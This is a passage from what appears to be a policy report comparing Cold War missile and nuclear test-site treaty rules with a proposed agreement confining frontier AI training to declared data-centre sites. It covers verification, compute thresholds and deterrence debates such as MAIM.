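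Analysts also disagreed about how much the narrow reading held back research. Holmes and Weinrod counted thirteen SDI projects that complied with it by testing only parts of systems or keeping their performance low. One was a set of infrared telescopes, carried on a Boeing 767, that could not reach full missile-defence performance. They argued that the narrow reading still ruled out the most essential tests, such as tracking a real missile from space in order to intercept it. The physicist Ashton Carter, who studied the classified test plans for the administration, concluded that researchers could address all the known questions about feasibility within the narrow reading. His question was more limited, because a technology can look feasible long before anyone has shown that a complete system works.

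The SDI weapon closest to being ready, a space-based rocket that would destroy a missile by hitting it, was of doubtful legality even under the broad reading. Holmes and Weinrod argued that infrared guidance and destruction by impact made it a new kind of system. Paul Nitze, the only American negotiator of the treaty who supported the broad reading, disagreed because the physics had been understood in 1972. The rocket was also plainly an interceptor missile, and Article V explicitly banned interceptor missiles in space.

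The Soviet government wanted stricter limits than the American defenders of the narrow reading did. Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from 1989, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that it wanted ABM research and tests confined to laboratories. He says the compromise at the 1987 Washington summit solved nothing. The two leaders endorsed the treaty "as signed in 1972" together with any testing it permitted, and each government continued to interpret this in its own way. In the later talks on space and defence, he writes, the record of each meeting repeated that of the one before.

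The US Senate did more to restrain the broad reading than the negotiations did. In 1988 it approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles on the condition that presidents keep to the interpretation they had shared with the Senate at ratification. Both supporters and opponents said in the debate that the same principle applied to the ABM Treaty. The Reagan administration had already been conducting its experiments under the narrow reading, though it claimed a right to the broad one.

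### The 1997 demarcation agreements

By the 1990s the United States wanted better defences against theatre missiles, which have shorter ranges than strategic ones and threaten troops or nearby countries. The ABM Treaty did not limit such defences, but it forbade giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles, and it did not define which missiles were strategic. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that in 1972 the two sides had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic, while by the 1990s China had a theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres. A defence against the Chinese missile might therefore have fallen under the treaty.

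The United States proposed that a defence should count as an ABM system only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reportedly reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia objected that a defence might work against its missiles even if nobody had tested it against one, and also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors. A ceiling of 3 kilometres per second would have allowed the US Army's main project, at about 2.8, but ruled out faster interceptors that the Navy was considering.

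The two governments signed a compromise in September 1997. It exempted systems with interceptors of up to 3 kilometres per second, provided that test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors were allowed under the same target limits, but each government would judge for itself whether they complied. For these faster systems, the agreement also banned space-based interceptors and space-based substitutes for them, such as lasers. The parties would notify each other of launches against ballistic targets and exchange information about their programmes every year.

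Test limits were attractive because an observer could measure a target's speed and range more easily than an interceptor's untested capability. But they did not remove Russia's worry, because a fast interceptor might still hit a strategic missile even if it had never been tested against one, and the agreement did not limit how many such interceptors a state could deploy.

The breakup of the Soviet Union also left the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan, and the treaty barred Russia from transferring ABM components to another country. A companion agreement would have made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint parties to the treaty, sharing one deployment area and fifteen test launchers. As the Congressional Research Service reports, President Clinton had not submitted any of these agreements to the Senate by April 2000, and they never took effect.

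### What consultation could settle

The Standing Consultative Commission worked best when both governments accepted a rule and needed to agree on what it meant in practice. It turned the disputes over Kamchatka and air-defence radars into written rules, and talks with the Soviet side also led to the inspection at Gomel. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner, attributed this success partly to secrecy. He testified in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that private meetings allowed candid exchanges but conflicted with the American preference for openness. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, so the public could not read the rules and had difficulty judging later accusations that they had been broken.

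In 1982 the Reagan administration reported that in every case the US had raised with the Commission, the Soviet Union had either stopped the activity or supplied information that eased American concerns. By 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was saying that the Commission had failed to resolve any significant issue. The Krasnoyarsk radar, discovered between those two statements, was a real example of such a failure. The Commission had no power to rule on a violation or order the radar's removal, and the Soviet Union dismantled it only after its leadership had changed policy.

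Consultation also failed where the governments wanted different things from the treaty. In the dispute over the broad reading, the administration wanted freedom to test in space and Moscow wanted to prevent it, so a better definition could not have resolved their disagreement. The demarcation talks stalled for a similar reason until Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a framework in Helsinki in March 1997.

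### Alaska and the end of the treaty

The last dispute was over five interceptor silos that the George W. Bush administration planned at Fort Greely in Alaska, a test site that the Pentagon said could double as an emergency defence. The cap on test launchers did little to prevent this dual use, because five launchers were well below the limit.

The older American ranges were more clearly for testing than Fort Greely, because interceptors at White Sands in New Mexico or on Kwajalein in the Pacific were badly placed to protect most of the United States. Fort Greely lay near the path of missiles from northeast Asia, so a test site there would have silos, power, communications and trained staff in a useful position before any decision to deploy. The government could then turn it into a small defence by adding interceptors and connecting them to suitable radars.

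Five interceptors would not have threatened Russia's large missile force, and a site built for tests might have performed poorly in a real attack. The site mattered because the treaty relied on a long delay between deciding to build a nationwide defence and completing it, and a test site in the right place would have shortened that delay without exceeding any numerical limit. A test site could therefore serve as a deployment prepared in advance, though the cap of fifteen launchers kept it small.

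The United States did not ask the Commission to decide whether Fort Greely could be a test range. In December 2001 the Bush administration instead invoked Article XV of the ABM Treaty, which let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Soviet Union had warned in 1991 that it might leave START if the ABM Treaty collapsed, but Nazarkin notes that Russia stayed in START when the American withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The US military installed the first interceptor at Fort Greely in July 2004, and the site became the main base of the American defence against long-range missiles.

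## What did START and the nuclear test treaties require of tests?

START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, limited how many launchers each side could keep for testing and required those launchers to stand at test ranges, but it did not confine missile tests to the ranges. It also used flight-test results to decide how many warheads a deployed missile counted for. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was stricter, allowing the United States and the Soviet Union to test nuclear weapons only at sites each had specified to the other. That makes it a closer model for confining AI training to declared sites.

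### How START counted test launchers

The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited each side to 1,600 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads in total. Every deployed launcher counted as holding a missile, even if the crew had removed it, so neither side could evade the limit by claiming that some of its silos were empty.

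Launchers for testing did not count towards the 1,600. They had a ceiling of their own, as did the missiles at test ranges. Both ceilings fell seven years after the treaty entered into force in December 1994. Article IV, which appears in the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, set these limits for each side:

| | First seven years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test launchers | 25 | 20 |
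| Mobile test launchers | 20 | 20 |
| All test launchers | 45 | 40 |
| Missiles at test ranges | 35 | 25 |

START limited the number of missiles at test ranges. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a US government commentary, explains that a state could otherwise have used them to reinforce its deployed force. From December 2001, each side could have 40 test launchers but only 25 missiles at its ranges. Most missiles of types no longer in service were exempt from the missile limit, so the remaining launchers could also have held missiles.

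Test launchers had to stay at test ranges, except those mounted on trains, which engineers needed to try out on the railway. Up to six of these could leave a range each year, for no more than thirty days at a time, and they had to return to the same range. Only one train, with at most three launchers, could be out at once.

A deployed mobile launcher could also visit a range. Its owner then had to choose whether to keep counting it toward the limit of 1,600 or count it toward the limit of twenty mobile test launchers. If it stayed among the 1,600, it had to leave within 45 days, and a range could hold only three such road-mobile launchers and three such rail-mobile launchers at once.

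New missiles had a similar in-between status. A missile remained a prototype for up to twenty flight tests, as long as its owner had deployed no launchers for it. Prototypes were allowed at test ranges but not at submarine bases or the maintenance facilities of missile bases, where they might have suggested that secret deployment had begun.

### The 100-kilometre rule

Article IV of START required test ranges to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for silo-based or rail-mobile intercontinental missiles, and from any area where road-mobile missiles operated. The rule was meant to prevent rapid reloading. A silo can be reloaded and fired again, so a force with many spare missiles nearby can fire more missiles than it has launchers.

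To counter this danger, START banned reloading a silo in under twelve hours or a mobile launcher in under four. It also limited the spare missiles at a silo base to two or four of each type, depending on how much loading equipment the base had. According to the US commentary, these limits on spares would have been severely undercut without the hundred-kilometre distance rule, because a test range could legally hold many missiles. A determined state could still have moved missiles to a base by road in a few hours, but the convoys would have travelled in the open, where satellites might have seen them.

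A second distance rule required training facilities to be at least 100 kilometres from test ranges. Each side could keep up to forty mobile launchers at its training facilities, loaded only with dummy missiles, and the negotiators did not want real missiles nearby. The existing training facility at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, was too close to the test range there. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the parties let it stay but limited it to twelve launchers.

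The ABM Treaty had no comparable distance rule for its ranges, which is partly why the silos at Fort Greely caused such difficulty.

### Where flight tests could take place

START did not generally require flight tests to start from a test range. Article VII, for example, included instructions for disposing of the canister left at a missile base after a flight test there. Submarines launched their test missiles at sea, while a "test range" in the treaty meant an area of land from which missiles were launched. The large American range at Cape Canaveral, which supported launches at sea, therefore did not count as a test range under START.

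The treaty did restrict where some tests could take place. A state could launch missile types it had withdrawn from service only from test launchers set aside for them or from space launch facilities. It could not launch any missile carrying reentry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads as they descend through the atmosphere) from a space launch facility.

Otherwise, the rules on flight tests depended on the missile's flight, wherever it began. The treaty defined a flight test as the launch and subsequent flight of a missile, which covered practice shots by ordinary crews as well as engineers' experiments. British missiles were an exception, although Britain bought its Trident missiles from the United States and tested them using American range facilities. US negotiators told the Soviet side that launches from British submarines were Britain's own affair, but that any long-range missile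 launched from American soil would count as American.

START therefore restricted where a state could keep test equipment much more than where it could test. A confinement rule written the same way would restrict where developers could put special training hardware but leave them free to train on ordinary hardware elsewhere.

### How tests set the warhead count

Satellite images can show how many silos there are but not how many warheads are inside a missile. For missiles that already existed in 1991, the two sides agreed on a number of warheads for each type. For a new type, they used the largest number of reentry vehicles that any missile of that type had carried in a flight test.

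A missile with several warheads releases them one after another, turning to aim each at its own target. Engineers could rehearse this manoeuvre without releasing anything, so START's total for each flight included both the reentry vehicles released and the manoeuvres made without a release.

Suppose a state tests a new missile twice. On the first flight, the missile releases two reentry vehicles. On the second, it releases three and simulates releasing two more. The second flight counts as five releases, so every deployed missile of that type counts as carrying five warheads. A force of 100 such missiles would use up 500 of the state's 6,000 allowed warheads, even if each missile carried only three.

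The obvious way to cheat would be to stop after the first flight and have the missile count as two. START dealt with this by setting a minimum based on throw-weight, which is roughly the payload a missile can deliver. The minimum was 40 percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. The US commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms each:

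0.40 × 1,100 ÷ 100 = 4.4, which becomes 4.

After its first flight, such a missile would therefore have counted as four warheads rather than two. Modern designs devote about half their throw-weight to reentry vehicles and the rest to fuel, guidance and the release mechanism. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient. The minimum did not automatically apply to multiple-warhead payloads of a fundamentally new design. The flight-test number applied to these until the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's equivalent of the Standing Consultative Commission, agreed on a rule.

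Once a missile type had been assigned a number of warheads, a state could not raise that number, or test or deploy the missile with more reentry vehicles. Inspectors could check deployed missiles. A state that tested a missile with many warheads therefore used up more of its allowance, while testing with few limited how it could use the missile later. This worked only because armed forces are reluctant to rely on a weapon in a configuration they have never flown.

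Bombers came under a similar rule. As long as the United States never tested long-range nuclear cruise missiles from a B-2 bomber, no B-2 counted as equipped to carry them.

### Sharing flight telemetry

Article X of START required a state to broadcast all the measurements taken on board a missile during a flight test. The state could not encrypt them, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. After the flight, it had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret them. The other side could use the tapes to check its estimates of the missile's throw-weight and the number of release manoeuvres it had made. The warhead count depended on that number.

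The testing state still decided what to measure, so it could keep something private by not measuring it. It could also encrypt or store the data on up to eleven flights a year, with at most four of any one type of multiple-warhead missile. A flight on which it did both counted as two of the eleven.

START's rules on concealment also made tests more visible than deployed forces. Article IX banned concealment that would hamper the other side's satellites and other sensors, and explicitly applied the ban to test ranges. The ban did not cover ordinary camouflage and shelter at missile bases, so a state could still hide its deployed missiles from attack, within limits. It had no similar reason to hide a test.

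### The exemption for space launches

A retired missile can put a satellite into orbit cheaply, and both sides wanted to keep that option. But a missile waiting to launch a satellite could be fitted with a warhead again. START therefore allowed each side up to five space launch facilities with up to twenty launchers in total, no more than ten of which could be silos or mobile launchers. A facility could not hold more missiles than launchers. Space launch facilities, like test ranges, had to be at least 100 kilometres from missile bases, but inspectors had no right to visit them.

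A state could turn part of a closed missile base into a space launch facility and keep the silos in that part. First it had to remove all the weapons, destroy the other silos and let inspectors confirm that the base had closed. The base could never reopen, and the remaining silos counted towards the limit of ten.

The two sides expected their needs to change, so they wrote "unless otherwise agreed" into the limits. This let the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission raise the limits without amending the treaty. A note in *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) records that on 17 July 2001 the commission raised the limit on silos and mobile launchers from ten to twelve, with no more than ten mobile.

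Two extra launchers made little military difference compared with a deployed force of up to 1,600 missiles and bombers, but the exemption had grown by a fifth in under seven years, at sites closed to inspectors. As a safeguard, the parties had to agree to the increase, whereas under the ABM Treaty's 1978 procedure a government only had to give notice of a new test range.

### What New START kept

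START expired in December 2009, and New START replaced it in February 2011. The new treaty kept test ranges as a separate category of site. It dropped the separate ceiling for test launchers and counted them toward an overall limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

New START also stopped using flight tests to count warheads. Instead, each side declared how many warheads its deployed missiles actually carried, and inspectors checked a sample. The two sides still exchanged telemetry, but for far fewer launches, at most five a year, and the launching side chose which ones. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

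### Named sites for nuclear explosions

A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left only underground tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, banned those with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty required each party to conduct all its nuclear weapon tests within testing areas whose boundaries it had given to the other. The parties also had to exchange information about the rock in those areas and the yields of some earlier tests. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but the strength of the signal depends on the rock as well as the yield, so a state could estimate yields much more accurately if it knew where the other side would test. A party could add a testing area, but it had to provide the boundaries and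 geological information before using it.

The protocol also had to deal with peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred of these, for jobs such as creating underground storage and putting out gas-well fires, and a nuclear device for digging a canal is hard to tell from a bomb. The protocol therefore counted any underground nuclear explosion at a specified test site as a weapon test, whatever the state called it, and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit of 150 kilotons to each individual peaceful explosion, so a state could not test a bigger bomb by calling the explosion peaceful, though it might still have learned something about weapons from a smaller one.

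The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, after the two governments had negotiated a new protocol with stronger verification. The protocol named the Nevada Test Site for the United States, and Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya for the Soviet Union. It also gave each side the right to measure the yield of the other's larger tests on site.

This rule is closer to a confinement rule than anything in the missile treaties, because it limited where states could test weapons but not where they could deploy them. The United States could test a warhead in Nevada and deploy it wherever other treaties allowed, much as a developer under a confinement rule could train a model at a declared site and run it anywhere.

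The Threshold Test Ban Treaty required every nuclear weapon test, however small, to take place at a specified site, and banned the largest tests even there. A confinement rule, by contrast, would restrict only the largest training runs to declared sites, so a developer could try to escape it by keeping a run just below the threshold or splitting it up.

The treaty also provides little evidence of how well such a rule works, because it entered into force in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet nuclear test, and the United States began a moratorium on its own tests in 1992.

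## Does the reasoning behind test ranges apply to AI training?

Some of the reasoning applies to AI training. Cold War test ranges let research continue, kept test equipment from becoming a working defence and put tests where the other side could watch them. A rule confining frontier training to declared sites could also let research continue and make it easier to watch. But it could not keep the trained models at those sites, because their weights are easy to copy.

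### Research as a hedge

The ABM Treaty's limits came from a fear that missile defences would speed up the arms race. If one side could stop most incoming missiles, the other would lose the ability to retaliate and would build more missiles to get through. This had already begun in the 1960s, when Soviet work on missile defence helped persuade the United States to put several warheads on each missile. Both governments wanted to prevent nationwide defences, but neither wanted to stop studying them. A government that gave up this research would have been years behind if the other side left the treaty.

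Test ranges let each side keep this hedge, which is where the comparison with AI is strongest. Each government could sign without fully trusting the other, because it would still have working designs and experienced engineers if the other broke the agreement. A ban on all research would have required much more of both governments, and satellites could not have verified it because they can't see inside laboratories.

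A confinement rule would likewise let the United States and China keep training their most capable models, and if the agreement collapsed, each would still have its researchers, chips and latest weights. That should make the rule easier to accept than a cap on the size of training runs. Daley considers a related bargain, in which two states declare and monitor large runs but may keep developing more capable models. He thinks it plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that expected its own lead to be decisive would have little reason to give its rival advance warning.

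Allowing research to continue as a hedge is also more dangerous in AI. Missile-defence research was tolerable because a successful test still left the other side years to respond. In AI, governments fear a much more capable model, and a rival would train it at a declared site. Confinement alone would allow that training, so limiting capability or pace would require further conditions at the sites.

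### Restricting development instead of use

A confinement rule would reverse the ABM Treaty's approach by restricting development and leaving use free, much as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did for nuclear weapons. Each approach is lenient towards the stage it treats as less dangerous. The Soviet Union could tolerate a few interceptors on Kwajalein because they protected nobody in the United States. A confinement rule would similarly assume that a model trained at a declared site is safe enough to run anywhere, which is open to dispute.

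Evidence of a violation would also disappear faster. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood in the wrong place for years, where satellites could photograph it, and the Soviet Union could undo the breach by demolishing it. An illegal training run might last weeks or months, after which the operator could return the chips to ordinary use. Only a file of weights would remain, and the rule would allow that file at any data centre. An inspector who found it would still have to show that the training took place outside a declared site.

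Daley argues that a government gets no warning if it discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He wants chips to report on their work during training, and he wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

### From a successful test to a working force

After a successful test, a state still needed years to build a working missile defence, though the planned silos in Alaska would have shortened that delay. A trained model needs no production line. The 200-gigabyte file of a model with 100 billion weights could pass through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. The receiving data centre needs suitable chips with enough memory, but it may already have them for running older models. A state's inference capacity is therefore like a set of launchers built before the missile. Separating training sites from inference sites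 by 100 kilometres, as START separated test ranges from missile bases, would achieve nothing.

A developer can deploy a trained model even from the training site. The 10,000 chips that would pre-train this model in about 17 days together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Generating one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so at the same rate the chips could produce 20 million tokens a second. Inference often uses chips less efficiently, but at a tenth of that rate they could still run 40,000 conversations at once, each at 50 tokens a second.

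The ABM Treaty's cap of fifteen test launchers has no useful counterpart in AI, because a site too small to run many copies of a frontier model would usually be too small to train one. Chip supply still limits deployment, since a state with a model's weights but few chips can run few copies. Chip controls may therefore restrict deployment more than any rule about where training happens.

Better security could make theft of the weights harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect models from the most capable states. These facilities would divide their systems into strictly separated parts, use devices that let data pass in only one direction, and rely on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND considers the technology ready and recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response.

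These measures help an owner who wants to keep the weights inside, but they do not stop an owner from sending a copy elsewhere, which a confinement rule would expressly permit. Allowing inference at any site would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from, unless every data centre that received them met a similar standard.

### What a known location can still do

When a missile test range was known, the other side knew where to point its satellites and station its tracking ships. Declared training sites would offer a similar benefit. Daley calls a large frontier run a reasonably visible industrial event, since it requires many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. Governments might hesitate to reveal where their data centres are, but Baker points out that they have accepted similar or worse disclosures. Nearly all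 states have declared the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Outsiders would learn less from a data centre than from a missile test. They can observe how far and how fast a missile travels in a test flight, and START required the testing state to share its telemetry. They can also observe a data centre's power supply and heat, but these do not reveal how capable a model is. If the site were declared, a government would know where to ask for access, but it would need the operator's cooperation to observe the training itself.

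One advantage training has over missile tests is that it is slower. A long-range missile completes its flight in about half an hour, too quickly for anyone to object. A frontier training run can take weeks or months, so another government could ask questions, request an inspection or demand a pause before the developer finished the model. Confining training to declared sites could therefore let other governments interrupt it as well as observe it, as long as the agreement included a way to act on what observers found.

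The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 has no verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article treats the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The two governments could exchange lists of training sites on the same basis. The lists would make later monitoring easier but would not give either side a right to stop a training run.

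### Data centres that rivals can attack

A government could also interrupt a rival's training by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence based on this possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project first, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Under MAIM, the expectation of such attacks should discourage any state from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence.

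The strategy depends partly on where the data centres are. Hendrycks and colleagues favour remote sites, so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians, and call this "city avoidance". They also want states to develop ways of telling destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that developers could not easily escape the threat of attack by building underground, because frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat.

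*Superintelligence Strategy* draws a parallel with the ABM Treaty, but with its limit on defences rather than its exception for test ranges. Each superpower stayed open to retaliation by limiting its defences, much as each would leave its AI projects open to sabotage under MAIM. A confinement rule would suit this strategy because rivals would know which sites to watch and would be less likely to attack a data centre that only serves consumers.

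MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliating after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain the difference. In its nuclear case, a first strike succeeds with probability π and brings the attacker a gain of V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D, and acting costs I either way. Striking pays only if

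πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, which means V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 1,020. If the other side protects its missiles so well that the chance falls to one in ten, the gain has to exceed 9,100. Forces that can survive an attack and retaliate therefore make waiting safer.

Under the model's assumptions, rivals could not retaliate in this way against the first state to control artificial general intelligence, because that state would dominate them in every field. A threat to respond after training has succeeded would then be empty, so rivals could deter the project only by threatening to interrupt it. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance, which some of MAIM's critics reject.

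### Would exposed sites invite a first strike?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, part of a RAND project, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would be watching for a moment of danger that nobody could identify with confidence, and might start a war by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service. The United States could mistake this for a superintelligence project and sabotage it. Each side might also strike early only because it expected the other to.

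Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that mistakes would be less likely if rivals discussed red lines, made the steps of escalation clear and verified each other's activities. They also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

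The reply is convincing about verification but less so about siting. If data centres are moved away from cities, an attack on them would harm fewer people, which makes the threat more credible but also makes the attack easier to order. Missile ranges were much less tempting targets, because destroying one would have left the other side's deployed missiles intact.

Deterrence also requires some idea of what would provoke an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation without human involvement would be a clear red line for MAIM. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring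 a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

A confinement rule would draw a more precise line by prohibiting frontier training outside declared sites, but a state could approach superintelligence at a declared site without crossing that line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses using force against AI projects, including a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky that countries in an agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Such enforcement depends on some stage of AI progress being both detectable and early enough for an attack to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Declared sites would help with detection but could not guarantee that the warning came in time.

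### Dispersal and hardening

Mazarr also doubts that MAIM's threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He would hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI infrastructure to make an attack even harder. He argues that the Cold War did not turn into open war because both sides had forces that could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM leaves valuable assets exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient, without restricting the pace of progress. Dispersing training would conflict directly with a rule that concentrates it at listed sites.

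Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening takes resources away from research. They also argue that if a state hardened its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, its rivals would have ample evidence of hostile intentions. That inference seems too strong, since a state with no plans for domination would also have good reason to protect an expensive industry. Their answer on credibility is better, because the threat could be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether, for example by pushing a rival away from the riskiest methods.

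Analysts disagree about dispersal largely because they disagree about how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance gives one country control. That would leave little reason to keep training sites vulnerable, though states might still want to watch them. If one training run could be decisive, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, dispersal would make it harder for rivals to notice the run in time.

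START banned concealment at test ranges but allowed some at missile bases. An AI agreement could likewise ban concealment of frontier training while allowing states to disperse and protect their inference capacity. This division would be harder to maintain than it was for missiles. A state that lost a test range would still have had its missiles, but a state that lost its main training site might fear falling behind permanently, and would have a strong incentive to keep a secret site in reserve.

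## What would a rule confining frontier training have to say?

A confinement rule would have to define the training it covers, identify the sites where states allow that training, and specify how AI chips may be used everywhere else. The table gives one possible version, with the treaty provision that each clause draws on.

| Question | Treaty device | Possible clause for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which training counts? | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited tests by yield. | Any training that brings a model's total above 10²⁶ FLOP. |
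| Which sites may do it? | START's parties exchanged coordinates and site diagrams. | Each state registers a limited number of data centres, with their chips and network links. |
| How does a state add a site? | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty required details of a new testing area before its first use. | The state supplies the site's details before the first frontier run there. |
| How much capacity may sites have? | The ABM Treaty capped launchers across all of a party's test ranges. | A cap on the number of chips that may work on one run, across all sites. |
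| What may run elsewhere? | The ABM Treaty forbade giving other equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles. | Inference and smaller training runs, on chips without the links for frontier training. |
| Who settles doubtful cases? | The Standing Consultative Commission discussed them in private. | A joint commission, with a short pause in the disputed run. |

Much of the wording could come from a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although MIRI wants a stricter agreement.

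### What the MIRI draft would allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban frontier training everywhere. Article IV prohibits any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for post-training (further training of an existing model) is 10²³ FLOP. No agreement could stop people from running the many large models whose weights are already public, but the lower limit is meant to prevent large modifications to them.

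Developers could train with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to report the run in advance and provide all the code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, but could not remove data or storage devices. During the run, an international technical body could request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities were worrying.

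The draft is less strict about inference. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Operators could keep running existing models there as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were not doing prohibited training. Otherwise, the operators would have to switch the chips off.

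The MIRI draft would therefore register nearly all large groups of AI chips and allow frontier training at none of them. A confinement rule would register only the training sites and allow frontier training there. MIRI would also restrict research on more efficient training methods and chips. Its reason is that better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate it cites. A confinement rule would not restrict research, so it would have to keep lowering its computation threshold to cover equally capable models.

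The two approaches could be stages of the same process. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could begin by sharing information about their AI hardware and notifying each other of major training runs, then negotiate limits on training. A list of declared training sites would fit between those steps.

### Which training counts

A confinement rule could use MIRI's definition of a training run, which covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With a narrower definition, developers could relabel their work to avoid the rule, much as a state might have relabelled a nuclear weapon test as a peaceful explosion.

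The rule would also have to specify how to count operations. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit. MIRI would count the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. This would stop a developer from halving its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

The rule would also have to say when a run ends, which is harder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether thresholds should count only pre-training or also later improvements and inference. Counting pre-training alone would make a confinement rule easy to evade. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer trains a model at one undeclared site with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then copies the weights to another and trains the model there with 9 × 10²⁵ more. Neither run crosses the threshold, but the model's training has used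 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in deciding when several explosions counted as one test. The protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty treated them as one if they took place within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. An AI rule could not use limits of time or distance, because a developer can store weights for months and resume training on another continent. The rule would have to keep a running total of the computation used to train the weights, and apply that total to every copy.

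The threshold depends on what the rule is for. MIRI set its ceiling below the frontier of 2025 because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. A confinement rule would let larger runs go ahead at declared sites, so its threshold could be higher. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define frontier models. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI. A threshold of 10²⁶ would send fewer developers to declared sites.

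### How long a run takes

The threshold also has to fit the number of chips that the rule allows at undeclared sites. The time a run takes is

T = C ÷ (n × r × u),

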